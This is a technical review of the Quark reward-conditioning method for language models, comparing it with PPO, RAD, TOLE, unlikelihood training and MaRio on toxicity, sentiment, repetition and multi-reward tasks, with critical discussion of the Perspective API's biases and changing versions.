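Quark and PPO are well ahead of the other methods. Quark lowers the toxicity probability by 93% and PPO by 92%, and both keep perplexity much closer to GPT-2's than the rest do. Quark's advantage over PPO is small by comparison, at 0.009 in toxicity probability. With 10,000 prompts, that is about three standard errors, so the choice of prompts probably doesn't explain it. But each figure appears to come from a single trained model, and another training run could change it. Lu and colleagues also implemented PPO themselves and describe a grid search over Quark's settings but not over PPO's, so a better-tuned PPO might have closed the gap.

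The WritingPrompts results are more favourable to Quark, whose toxicity probability is 0.018, compared with 0.048 for PPO. GPT-2 was more toxic on these story prompts than on the original test, so they weren't easier. Quark therefore seems to have learned a less toxic way of writing that carries over to new kinds of prompts, rather than memorising safe replies to the old ones.

### What human raters found

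Lu and colleagues also asked crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare texts. For 100 prompts from each dataset, they paired two continuations from Quark with two from each other method, and three raters judged each pair. The raters chose the text that was less rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, the one that followed more naturally from the prompt, and the one that was more grammatical and coherent. The table shows how often they preferred Quark's text, followed by how often they preferred the other method's:

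| Quark compared with | Less toxic, RealToxicityPrompts | Less toxic, WritingPrompts | More fluent, RealToxicityPrompts | More fluent, WritingPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 21% to 7% | 18% to 6% | 26% to 19% | 26% to 21% |
| PPLM | 20% to 8% | 25% to 8% | 27% to 17% | 31% to 23% |
| GeDi | 15% to 6% | 16% to 11% | 29% to 15% | 41% to 14% |
| DExperts | 14% to 10% | 16% to 7% | 26% to 21% | 38% to 21% |
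| DAPT | 12% to 12% | 16% to 10% | 23% to 18% | 33% to 23% |
| PPO | 12% to 12% | 15% to 8% | 28% to 18% | 32% to 20% |

In Lu and colleagues' results, raters found Quark's text less toxic, more topical and more fluent than every baseline's on both datasets, with four exceptions. On RealToxicityPrompts, Quark tied with PPO and DAPT on toxicity and with DExperts on topicality. On WritingPrompts, it tied with the original GPT-2 on topicality. Lu and colleagues nevertheless state that Quark did better in every comparison.

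The tie with DAPT is surprising because the Perspective API gives DAPT ten times Quark's toxicity probability. But the automatic test depends on the worst of 25 continuations, while the raters saw only two per prompt, chosen at random. By the equal-risk calculation above, 200 continuations from each model would include about six toxic ones for GPT-2, four for DAPT, and less than one each for PPO and Quark. The raters must therefore have seen very few texts that the API would rate as toxic, so most of their preferences must concern milder differences in tone. In most comparisons they apparently had no preference, since the two shares in the comparison with PPO add up to only 24%.

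The sample is also small. If each comparison with another method counts as one independent observation, each dataset has 200, and the standard error of the difference between the two shares is about 3.5 percentage points. Quark then leads GPT-2 by almost four standard errors on RealToxicityPrompts and PPO by about two on WritingPrompts. The ratings are good evidence that Quark made GPT-2 less offensive, but only modest evidence that it did so better than PPO.

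### Steering sentiment

For sentiment, Lu and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and trained on 85,000 of them. The reward was the output of a version of DistilBERT, a small language model, fine-tuned on the SST-2 sentiment dataset to classify sentences as positive or negative. They trained separately for positive and negative sentiment.

The test used 2,500 negative prompts, 2,500 positive ones and 5,000 neutral ones. Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation*, explain that these labels depend on what GPT-2 writes after a prompt, not on the prompt's own wording. A negative prompt is therefore one that GPT-2 tends to continue negatively. The figures below are the average percentages of 25 continuations that DistilBERT classified as positive:

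| Method | Aim positive: negative prompts | Aim positive: neutral prompts | Perplexity | Aim negative: positive prompts | Aim negative: neutral prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.00 | 50.02 | 11.42 | 99.08 | 50.02 | 11.42 |
| CTRL | 18.88 | 61.81 | 43.79 | 79.05 | 37.63 | 35.94 |
| DExperts | 36.42 | 94.46 | 25.83 | 35.99 | 3.77 | 45.91 |
| PPO | 43.13 | 94.10 | 15.16 | 32.22 | 3.65 | 15.54 |
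| Quark | 46.55 | 95.00 | 14.54 | 27.50 | 2.75 | 14.72 |

Sentiment is easy to steer after a neutral prompt. Quark reaches the target sentiment in 95% of continuations when the target is positive and 97% when it is negative, and PPO and DExperts come close. When the target is positive but the prompt is negative, more than half of Quark's continuations are still negative. It does better in the other direction, making 72.5% of continuations negative after a positive prompt.

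This pattern fits the earlier discussion of hard prompts. GPT-2 wrote essentially no positive continuations for the negative test prompts. If the same was true of similar training prompts, the model would have had almost no top-bin examples from them at first. It would have had slightly more from positive prompts, since about 1% of GPT-2's continuations for those were negative. The classifier may also contribute to the asymmetry, which Lu and colleagues don't discuss.

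Steering sentiment can also change what a text claims. After the prompt "The Mariners are known to", GPT-2 wrote that the baseball team was looking for a second baseman, possibly because of an injury. Quark, trained for positive sentiment, wrote that the team's defence was among the best in the league. The reward measures only tone, so training can replace an unwelcome claim with a pleasant one whether or not it's true. Similarly, in one of the toxicity examples, Quark continued "The reason why the Muslims were unable to" by saying that they couldn't establish the first city in North Africa because they lacked the infrastructure. The sentence contains no insult, but it presents a made-up failure as a fact about a religious group.

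Human raters compared the sentiment models on 100 positive and 100 negative prompts. When the aim was positive text, they rated Quark's output more positive than GPT-2's in 58% of comparisons and less positive in 4%. Against PPO, the figures were 16% and 6%. When the aim was negative text, Quark led GPT-2 by 47% to 14% and PPO by 37% to 21%. With 200 comparisons for each direction, both leads over PPO are about three standard errors, so the human evidence for Quark over PPO is stronger on sentiment than on toxicity. Quark's leads over GeDi (39% to 31%) and DExperts (37% to 29%) in the negative direction are less certain.

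Lu and colleagues again describe Quark as more topical and more fluent than all previous methods, although it ties with GeDi on fluency when steering toward positive sentiment and with DAPT on both measures when steering toward negative sentiment. The fluency ratings also conflict with perplexity. Raters preferred Quark's positive text to GPT-2's for fluency by 36% to 10%, even though Quark's perplexity was higher (14.54 versus 11.42). Perhaps positive text reads better than negative text, or perplexity is a poor guide to fluency at differences of this size.

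### Using the reward as the test

Lu and colleagues used the Perspective API both to train the toxicity model and to evaluate it, and used DistilBERT in the same way for sentiment. This is the most serious criticism of the automatic results, because a model trained on a classifier's scores can learn the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier rates sarcastic contempt as harmless, training won't discourage it, and a test with the same classifier won't count it as toxic.

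PPO trained on the same scores as Quark, so access to the test metric can't explain the difference between those two, but it could explain part of Quark's lead over the other methods. Deng and Raffel (2023) point out in *Reward-Augmented Decoding* that Quark and PPO both trained on the classifier that graded the sentiment test. The other methods may also have had some of this advantage. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) count DExperts as part of a wider circular practice in which researchers labeled training data with Perspective scores and then graded the resulting models with Perspective.

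Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their trained models inherit the API's biases, but they cite human ratings as confirmation that the text is less toxic. Raters preferred Quark's text to GPT-2's by three to one, which is reasonable evidence that Quark didn't merely exploit the classifier's errors. The ratings don't fully answer concerns about relying on the API, though, because they didn't confirm its ranking of Quark above PPO and DAPT on RealToxicityPrompts. The raters' instructions also repeated most of Perspective's public definition of toxicity, so the ratings checked the classifier's scores but didn't test whether the definition was a good one.

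A more direct check would be to grade the model with a classifier that wasn't used to train it. Li and colleagues ran a similar check in 2024, but they left out an important detail, as described below.

### A scorer that changes over time

Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs the Perspective API, has updated the underlying model without giving users version numbers or a change log. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, studied the effect on published results and warned against comparing scores across studies. As Hartmann and colleagues recount, the newer version relabelled about 10,000 prompts in RealToxicityPrompts from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 from non-toxic to toxic, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models in HELM, a widely used set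 of benchmarks.

Deng and Raffel's tables show what this did to the comparisons with Quark. They rescored the older methods' text in May and June 2023 but kept the 2022 figures for PPO and Quark:

| Method | Toxicity probability in Lu and colleagues' table | Toxicity probability in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.520 | 0.257 |
| PPLM | 0.518 | 0.240 |
| DAPT | 0.360 | 0.093 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 0.055 |
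| DExperts | 0.128 | 0.021 |
| PPO | 0.044 | not rescored |
| Quark | 0.035 | not rescored |

The perplexities are the same in both papers, so the generated text evidently hadn't changed. The API update alone halved GPT-2's toxicity probability. DExperts now appears less toxic than Quark only because its score comes from the newer version.

Deng and Raffel explain that PPO and Quark had optimised the old scores directly, so training with the new API would have produced different models. That is a good reason not to treat rescored text as the best either method could do, but the table still has two different measures in the same column. Lu and colleagues had released their trained Quark model, so reporting new scores for its text alongside the 2022 figure would have been more informative.

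The original comparison may have a smaller version of the same problem. Lu and colleagues took the scores for every baseline except PPO, including GPT-2, from Liu and colleagues' 2021 paper, and scored their own models between January and May 2022. If Jigsaw updated the API in between, the update could explain part of the drop from 0.520 to 0.035. It probably doesn't explain most of the drop, because Quark's 0.035 is still 86% below GPT-2's much lower 2023 score of 0.257. The comparison with PPO should be more reliable, because Lu and colleagues trained and scored both models themselves.

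### Steering without retraining

Deng and Raffel's own method, Reward-Augmented Decoding (RAD), shows how much control is possible without changing the language model. At each step, RAD takes the k most probable next tokens and appends each one to the text so far. A small reward model, a fine-tuned version of GPT-2 small, predicts how well each extended text fits the desired attribute. RAD then samples the next token from

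softmax(z + βρ)

where z contains the language model's raw scores for the k tokens, ρ contains their predicted rewards between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the steering. This β isn't the KL coefficient in Quark. At β = 50, a token whose reward is 0.05 higher than another's becomes about 12 times as probable relative to it, since e^(50 · 0.05) is 12.2.

RAD's toxicity reward model learned from two million comments labeled by humans, so it didn't train on the API's own scores. With k = 20 and β = 50, RAD had a toxicity probability of 0.014 and a perplexity of 13.06, while Quark had 0.035 and 12.47. The toxicity scores aren't directly comparable because RAD's comes from the 2023 API, after an update that halved GPT-2's toxicity probability. If the update also halved Quark's, it would be about 0.017, close to RAD's, so neither method is clearly better at reducing toxicity.

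The sentiment comparison is easier to interpret because the DistilBERT classifier is a fixed model. With k = 20 and β = 30, RAD made 43.9% of continuations positive after negative prompts, at a perplexity of 16.7. Quark reached 46.6% at a perplexity of 14.5. Stronger steering with k = 50 and β = 60 raised RAD's figure to 63.6%, but perplexity rose to 39.2. Quark's text is therefore more fluent at a similar level of control, while RAD can steer sentiment further but with less fluent text. Quark had the advantage of training with the same classifier used for evaluation. RAD had a weaker form of this advantage because some of its reward model's training data came from SST-2, the dataset used to train that classifier.

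Quark needs a training run for each model and attribute, but afterwards it generates text with nearly the same amount of computation as the original model. RAD multiplies the computation per token by 3.4 on GPT-2 large, but adds only about 3% on Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model (2023), because the reward model is much smaller than LLaMA.

In Deng and Raffel's LLaMA experiments, the 65-billion-parameter model had almost the same toxicity probability (0.215) as the 7-billion-parameter model (0.212). RAD with β = 100 reduced the larger model's toxicity probability to 0.081 but raised its perplexity from 10.4 to 12.3. RAD was less effective on LLaMA than on GPT-2, possibly because LLaMA and the reward model split text into tokens differently.

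### Rewarding single tokens

Li and colleagues' algorithm, TOLE (short for token-level), is closer to Quark. It also samples text from the model, stores it with rewards, and sorts the rewards into quantiles. But it gives every token its own reward instead of giving one score to the whole text:

r = f( P(c | text with the new token) − P(c | text before it) )

Here c is the desired attribute, P is a classifier's estimate that the text has it, and f is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the classifier gives "The driver was" a 0.90 probability of being non-toxic. If adding "stupid" lowers that probability to 0.30, the token's reward is f(−0.60) = 0.35. If adding "late" raises it to 0.92, the reward is f(0.02) = 0.505.

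This resembles the token-by-token form of Bayes' rule from the section on why the loop works. Quark's model has to learn from many scored texts how each word changes the chance of success. TOLE estimates that change directly with the classifier and uses the estimate in a policy-gradient update, so it needs no reward tokens.

TOLE also adds random noise to each reward while keeping the reward within its quantile. Li and colleagues added the noise to stop the model from learning the classifier's exact preferences, and found that it kept the text more varied. In their tests, using 3, 5, 7 or 9 quantiles made little difference to the final result. Unlike Quark, TOLE removes old samples from its pool after a set number of rounds.

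Li and colleagues report new results for Quark and PPO alongside TOLE's. The first two columns give the automatic toxicity results, and the last two give the share of continuations with the desired sentiment after prompts of the opposite sentiment:

| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Positive after negative prompts | Negative after positive prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
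| PPO | 0.288 | 0.130 | 43.13% | 68.12% |
| Quark | 0.237 | 0.118 | 47.32% | 70.50% |
| TOLE | 0.206 | 0.105 | 69.36% | 72.81% |

A separate group got sentiment results for Quark close to the original 46.55% and 72.50%, which supports the original findings. But Quark's toxicity probability is more than three times as high as in 2022, and PPO's is about three times as high. The API update doesn't easily explain these increases, because it generally lowered scores.

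The choice of reward may explain the difference. Li and colleagues trained TOLE with their own toxicity classifier and tested it with the Perspective API, but they don't say which of the two they used to train Quark. If they used their own classifier, the difference is a rough estimate of how much Quark had gained from training on the test metric. Quark would still reduce GPT-2's toxicity probability by 77%, instead of 93%. If they used the API, the difference must come from something else, such as different settings or a shorter training run.

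The toxicity table also appears to mix old and new numbers. Its GPT-2 scores on RealToxicityPrompts are identical to those from 2022. On WritingPrompts, two baselines have the same pair of toxicity scores, 0.442 and 0.363, which are also Lu and colleagues' figures for DAPT. This looks like a copying error, though it doesn't affect the rows for Quark and TOLE.

TOLE's largest gain is on negative prompts, where it produces positive text 69% of the time compared with Quark's 47%. Its reward classifier was different from the test classifier, so training on the test metric can't explain the gain. The gap was much smaller in human ratings, as it was between Quark and PPO. Five students rated how well the text matched the desired sentiment from 0 to 10, and gave TOLE 8.2 and Quark 8.0. For non-toxicity the scores were 8.2 and 7.9, and both methods scored 7.0 for fluency on both tasks.

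### What Perspective gets wrong

Quark can only remove toxicity that its scorer detects, and that scorer, the Perspective API, makes systematic mistakes. In Jigsaw's own early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" received a high toxicity score only because it mentioned an identity. Later studies reviewed by Hartmann and colleagues found that the API too often flags African-American English, writing about LGBTQIA+ people, and reclaimed slurs. It also misses hateful text that relies on background knowledge rather than offensive words.

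In Quark's loop, these mistakes would affect which bin a sample enters. Suppose the model writes a friendly sentence about a gay couple and a bland one about the weather, and the API scores them 0.70 and 0.95 for non-toxicity. The sentence about the couple may land in the third bin and the one about the weather in the top bin. Over many samples like these, the model would learn that text after the top token rarely mentions gay people, and its score on the automatic toxicity test would improve. Lu and colleagues didn't measure how often the trained model mentions different groups or writes in different dialects, so the size of this effect is unknown.

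Perspective scores also aren't calibrated, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of readers would find the text toxic. This matters more for testing than for training, because Quark's training uses only the order of the scores. Toxicity probability depends on their values, since it counts a text as toxic when its score exceeds a fixed threshold, which Deng and Raffel give as 0.5. A different threshold would change the result and could change the ranking of methods as close as Quark and PPO.

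The definition of toxicity is also uncertain. Jigsaw describes a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues report that the training data's labellers were allowed to mark a comment as toxic for either reason alone. They also cite evidence that toxic posts can keep people on social media for longer, which conflicts with the idea that toxicity drives people away. The API scores each text without its context, although the same words can be a joke between friends or an attack on a stranger.

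Toxicity scoring is uneven across languages. One abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Lu and colleagues worked in English, so this doesn't affect their results, but applying the same method to Hindi would mean training on a reward that misses obvious abuse.

### Testing after Perspective

The Perspective API will run through December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, which offers no help with moving to another tool. Jigsaw stopped handling requests for access and larger quotas in February, so a team without a large existing quota probably can't repeat the toxicity experiment even now, and nobody will be able to repeat it as published from 2027.

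Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Researchers can use this archive to compare a new classifier with Perspective, but not to score new text from a language model. Hartmann's group recommends using it only for historical comparisons. For new evaluations, they advise human labels where possible, or open-weight classifiers whose exact version anyone can download and rerun.

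None of the available replacements for Perspective is a complete solution. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's public datasets, so its scores reflect much the same definition of toxicity. According to its documentation, it rates swearing as toxic whatever the writer's tone. OpenAI's moderation service is free and sorts text into thirteen fixed categories, but OpenAI can change the model behind it, just as Jigsaw did with Perspective. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are open-weight models that classify text using a written policy supplied with each request. Researchers can define harmful text exactly, but two studies with different policies don't measure the same thing. Researchers therefore need to publish the policy and the model version with their results.

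Any of these could in principle replace Perspective as Quark's reward, provided it returns a graded score rather than just "safe" or "unsafe". A new experiment should also train with one classifier and test with another, preferably one built from different data. Without any further training, anyone can also generate new text from Lu and colleagues' released model and from GPT-2, and score both with a current classifier that wasn't used to train either model.

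## Can it stop a model from repeating itself?

A program can measure repetition by counting, whereas toxicity and sentiment rewards depend on a classifier. Lu and colleagues used such a count as the reward in their third experiment, which addresses text degeneration, an old fault of language models. The model repeats a phrase and may keep repeating it until it reaches the length limit. *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a model that continues a story by repeating "We're going to crash".

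### Why greedy decoding gets stuck

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) found that decoding methods that search for the most probable text tend to produce bland text or loops, and proposed nucleus sampling as a remedy. Welleck and colleagues found that 43% of the n-grams (sequences of n tokens) in a model's continuations were repeats when it used greedy decoding, compared with 0.5% in human text.

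According to *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022), the more often a sentence has already appeared in the text, the more likely the model is to repeat it. Greedy decoding can't leave a loop once every token of the repeated phrase is the most probable next token.

In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) work out when other decoding methods can escape a loop. Suppose a repeated sentence has ten tokens and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.95. Sampling from the full distribution completes another copy with probability 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60, so the loop lasts about 1.5 more copies on average. Greedy decoding repeats the sentence forever. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 does too, because the repeated token's probability alone exceeds the threshold and the sampler discards every alternative.

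### Turning repetition into a reward

For a continuation y, the share of repeated n-grams is

rep-n(y) = 100 · (1 − unique n-grams / total n-grams)

The text "the dog ran and the dog barked" has six two-word sequences, of which five are different, so its rep-2 is 16.7. Its three-word sequences are all different, so its rep-3 is 0. Quark's reward combines three lengths:

diversity(y) = (1 − rep-2/100) · (1 − rep-3/100) · (1 − rep-4/100)

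A continuation with a rep-2 of 20, a rep-3 of 10 and a rep-4 of 5 scores 0.80 · 0.90 · 0.95 = 0.684. Text that loops scores close to zero because looping raises all three numbers.

Human-written Wikipedia text averages a reward of only 0.95 out of a possible 1, according to *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation* (Su, Lan and colleagues, 2022). Ordinary writing reuses word pairs like "of the", and the reward slightly discourages even this repetition. The reward also ignores meaning, so a random list of words would score 1.

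### The Wikipedia experiment

Lu and colleagues used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 100 million words. They started from a version of GPT-2 base fine-tuned on the same articles and tested every method with greedy decoding.

Exploration used equal numbers of greedy and nucleus samples. In tests by Su and colleagues, the ordinary fine-tuned model had a diversity of 0.04 with greedy decoding and 0.94 with nucleus sampling. With eight bins, the bottom four in the first pool would therefore contain mostly greedy text, and the top four mostly nucleus samples. A pool of greedy text alone would have contained few good examples for the top token.

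### Penalising single tokens

The strongest baseline was unlikelihood training, which Welleck and colleagues developed specifically against repetition. It adds a second term to the usual loss at each position t:

L_t = −log p(x_t | x_<t) − α · Σ_{c in C_t} log(1 − p(c | x_<t))

The first term raises the probability of the correct next token x_t. The second lowers the probability of every token in C_t, the set of tokens that have already appeared in the text, excluding the correct one. The coefficient α sets the strength of this second term. A token in C_t with probability 0.9 adds 2.30α to the loss, while one with probability 0.05 adds 0.05α.

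This version trains on human-written text, so the model never trains on its own repetitive output. In a second stage, the model generates greedy continuations, and the loss penalises each token that belongs to a repeated n-gram. In Welleck and colleagues' tests, the first stage cut the share of repeated four-word sequences in greedy text from 44% to 28%, and the second cut it to 6% after 1,500 updates. The share in human text was 0.6%.

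Another baseline, Su and colleagues' SimCTG, trains the model to give different tokens clearly different internal representations.

### Results

In the table below, MAUVE measures how closely the generated text resembles human text overall, with 1 as the best score. Human raters judged overall quality from 1 to 5. Perplexity here measures how well each model predicts real Wikipedia text, whereas in the toxicity experiment it measured how well a larger model predicted the generated text.

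| Method | rep-2 | Diversity | MAUVE | Human overall score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.21 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 1.96 | 24.23 |
| SimCTG | 67.36 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.08 | 23.82 |
| Unlikelihood | 24.12 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 3.00 | 28.57 |
| Quark | 39.89 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 2.77 | 26.22 |
| Quark and unlikelihood | 18.76 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 3.87 | 27.97 |
| Human-written text | 3.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 4.07 | – |

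Quark alone removes much of the repetition, but less than unlikelihood training does. Combining the two does better than either alone on repetition, MAUVE and human ratings. The combined model still repeats two-word sequences almost five times as often as people do.

The ratings come from 100 prompts, and raters agreed moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.42 for overall quality (1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is chance). If individual ratings vary by about one point, the difference between two methods has a standard error of roughly 0.14, so the combination's lead of 0.87 over unlikelihood alone is very unlikely to be chance. The combination's gap of 0.20 to human text and unlikelihood's lead of 0.23 over Quark are too small to measure reliably.

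The combination also raises perplexity from 24.23 to 27.97, so the model gives the correct next token about 13% less probability on average. With Quark alone, perplexity rises about half as much, but the model's first choice for the next token is correct more often, 41.6% of the time instead of 39.6%.

A sample from Lu and colleagues' appendix shows that the reward can miss contradictions. The prompt describes an air force officer's career up to 1950. In the ordinary model's continuation, he is promoted to lieutenant colonel every year from 1951 to 1963. Quark's version varies the ranks and adds new posts, but he is still promoted repeatedly. The combined model writes a fluent biography with almost no repetition, but it has him die in 1953 and marry in 1963.

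Greedy decoding also makes some competing methods look weaker than they are. Su and colleagues designed SimCTG for contrastive search, a decoding method that avoids tokens whose representations resemble those of earlier tokens. With contrastive search, SimCTG reaches a diversity of 0.95 and a MAUVE of 0.94. *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation* (2022) later found that GPT-2 large may not need SimCTG training for contrastive search to work well, although GPT-2 small does.

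Su and colleagues got a rep-2 of 4.45 and a MAUVE score of 0.90 from the ordinary model by using nucleus sampling, with no further training. Both scores are better than the combined model's results with greedy decoding. But Su and colleagues' raters gave the sampled text 2.92 for coherence, compared with 3.70 for human text. Quark's result therefore matters most to users who need greedy decoding, such as those who want the same output every time.

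### Why the two methods add up

Lu and colleagues attribute unlikelihood's advantage to its loss, which is differentiable and measures repetition directly. A program can identify the token that completes a repeated phrase, and the loss lowers that token's probability. Quark has only one score for the whole continuation. This disadvantage is specific to repetition. Nobody can list in advance every token that makes a text toxic, so a score for the whole text is more useful for reducing toxicity.

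Quark's reward bins probably add a second difficulty, because text that has begun to loop scores badly and so rarely appears after the top reward token in training. The model therefore gets little training in leaving a loop when that token is in front of the prompt. The second stage of unlikelihood training does train the model at positions where the text has begun to loop.

Unlikelihood training only teaches the model what to avoid. Its first stage penalises any earlier token that isn't the correct next one, including common words that the text may soon need again. This may be why it has the highest perplexity in the table. Quark instead gives the model whole continuations with little repetition to imitate. Adding the unlikelihood loss may help Quark explore by making varied samples more common. In Lu and colleagues' training curves, the reward rises faster with the unlikelihood loss than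 without it, which fits this explanation.

The size of the benefit is less certain, because some of the improvement could come from longer training. The unlikelihood baseline trained for 40,000 steps in total, while the Quark runs added 60,000 steps to a model that had already been fine-tuned. Lu and colleagues could have checked this by training the unlikelihood baseline for another 60,000 steps.

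### Repetition in reasoning models

Larger models and better instruction data made looping less common, but it returned with reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested open models on competition mathematics and counted a response as looping if some 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model that had produced its training data, looped in 4%. The smaller model looped more on hard problems (51%) than on easy ones (13%).

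Pipis and colleagues attribute this to imperfect learning. Suppose the training data takes a useful next step 70% of the time and restates an earlier fact 30% of the time. If the model can't tell the right step from four wrong ones, it splits the 70% evenly among all five, 14% each. Restating the fact is now the most probable choice, so greedy decoding always picks it. A higher temperature (more random sampling) breaks most loops, but the smaller models still write much longer answers than their teacher because the underlying error remains.

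In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built a set of 700 problems that tend to cause loops, such as long division and logical paradoxes. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 looped on 62% of them. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, closed models from 2025, looped on 4.7% and 5.3% with reasoning switched on. Repeated digits were common in all kinds of models, while repeated statements occurred mainly in reasoning models.

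Duan and colleagues also found that a model usually restates the same idea in different words before it repeats itself exactly. A count like rep-n would miss this early phase, and some failures never go beyond it. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026), a 26-billion-parameter model used up its token budget in 34 of 48 runs on prompts chosen because they cause loops. Of those 34 runs, 17 ended in an exact loop, and in the other 17 the model was still correcting itself when the budget ran out.

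### Current treatments

Many programs that run open models lower the probability of repeated text during decoding. One popular method, DRY, increases its penalty with the length of the passage that the next token would repeat. It restarts the count at line breaks, colons and quotation marks to protect formatting, so short repeated lines in lists or data files can go unpenalized. Chen and Wang also found that DRY lowered accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks by 2.5 to 14.2 points. They propose basing the penalty on how often the same continuation has already occurred, instead of the length of the repeated passage. This kept the default accuracy, and only one of 1,800 structured outputs ran to the length limit, although itemised lists contained fewer new items.

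Other developers train models not to loop. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* describes a method that finds the first token of the first repeat in a looping response and trains the model to prefer other plausible tokens at that position. Liquid AI reports that this reduced looping from 10.2% to 1.4% in an early version of its 2.6-billion-parameter model, and from 22.9% to 1% in Qwen3.5-4B. Longer training tended to damage the model and often created new loops. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes using the same method in a short stage before reinforcement learning. Like unlikelihood training, the method acts on the individual token that causes the repetition.

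Rewards for whole responses are also still used. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* reports that, for a smaller reasoning model, training on preferred and rejected responses, with looping ones always rejected, reduced loops from 14.98% to 4.32%. Reinforcement learning with a penalty on repeated n-grams, applied early in training, then reduced them to 0.36%. That penalty is similar to Quark's diversity reward, and it too worked alongside another method.

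Reinforcement learning can also cause repetition. *AdaThink-Med* (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on medical questions with a reward that adjusted the length of its reasoning. Without an n-gram penalty, the model repeated phrases until it reached the token limit, and its average accuracy was 13.26%, compared with 55.59% with the penalty. Qwen-2.5 models didn't need the penalty, so the risk depends on the starting model as well as the reward.

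## How are several rewards handled at once?

Writing usually needs several qualities. A sentence rewritten in Shakespeare's style, for example, should sound like Shakespeare, read fluently and keep its meaning. Quark sorts samples by a single number, so a user with several scorers can either multiply the scores into one reward, which leaves the training loop unchanged, or sort the pool once for each reward and put several reward tokens in front of every prompt. The tokens can all be used from the start of training or introduced in stages.

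### What a product hides

Suppose a lopsided text scores 0.9 for style and 0.4 for meaning, and a balanced text scores 0.6 for both. Multiplying the scores gives 0.36 for each text, so Quark would treat the two as equally good. With separate tokens and three bins per reward, cut at one third and two thirds, the lopsided text would get the top style token and the middle meaning token. The balanced text would get the middle token for both. The model could still learn about style from the lopsided text.

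A product penalizes a very weak score more than a sum does. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same sum as 0.5 and 0.5, but their product is 0.09 rather than 0.25. However, a product can rank better text lower when a score is negative. If one score is −0.1, raising the other from 0.3 to 0.9 lowers the product from −0.03 to −0.09.

Separate tokens also make a stricter request. The table below is an illustration that assumes two independent scores, each spread uniformly from 0 to 1:

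| Request | Share of the pool | Lowest possible value of either score | Mean product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of 5 bins, sorted by product | 20% | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Top of 25 bins, sorted by product | 4% | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Both top tokens, 5 bins each | 4% | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Asking for the top token for both rewards gives much better text than asking for the top fifth by their product, but so does splitting the product into 25 bins and asking for the top one. A fair test of separate tokens should therefore compare equally strict requests.

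Requiring the top token for every reward can exclude nearly all samples. With three independent rewards, only 0.8% of the pool would qualify, and with conflicting rewards, there might be no qualifying samples. With several tokens, a user can request a combination that no sample has, and the model must then combine what it learned separately about each token.

### MaRio

Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation*, compared a product with separate tokens. Their group included Ximing Lu, Quark's first author, and they called their method MaRio (Multi-rewArd RatIOnalization). They trained T5-large, a Google language model with 0.7 billion parameters, to answer multiple-choice questions by writing a short explanation followed by an answer. They used four rewards:

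| Reward | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Whether the explanation makes sense, according to VERA, an 11-billion-parameter model that judges commonsense statements | 0 to 1 |
| Consistency | How much the explanation raises the probability of the correct answer | −1 to 1 |
| Diversity | How little the explanation repeats itself, by the same formula as in Quark's repetition experiment | 0 to 1 |
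| Correctness | Whether the model's answer is right | 0 or 1 |

Scoring consistency requires two small models. One predicts the answer from the question alone, and the other predicts it from the question and the explanation. If the first gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and the second gives it 0.8, the explanation scores 0.3.

Small models rarely write good explanations unaided, so Ramnath and colleagues started with GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model. They sampled five explanations for each training question and kept those that led to the right answer. They then fine-tuned T5-large on these explanations. The resulting model was both their supervised baseline and the reference model for the KL penalty, so the penalty kept MaRio close to a model that could already write explanations. They also added GPT-3's explanations to the data pool so that it held good examples from the start.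 Ramnath and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend heavily on this data.

Classic MaRio sorts the pool separately by each of four rewards, with two bins for correctness and five for each of the others, and puts one token per reward in front of every question. This allows 250 combinations. Additive MaRio starts with the tokens for one reward and adds the tokens for another after a set number of steps, until all four rewards are in use.

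Four rewards can appear in 24 orders, and Additive MaRio can add new tokens on the left or the right, which makes 48 versions. To narrow the choice, Ramnath and colleagues ranked the rewards by how well the supervised model already did on each, then tried strongest first and weakest first. Neither order was always better. Their printed formula for strength, (maximum − score)/(maximum − minimum), gives higher values to weaker rewards, so it needs to be reversed.

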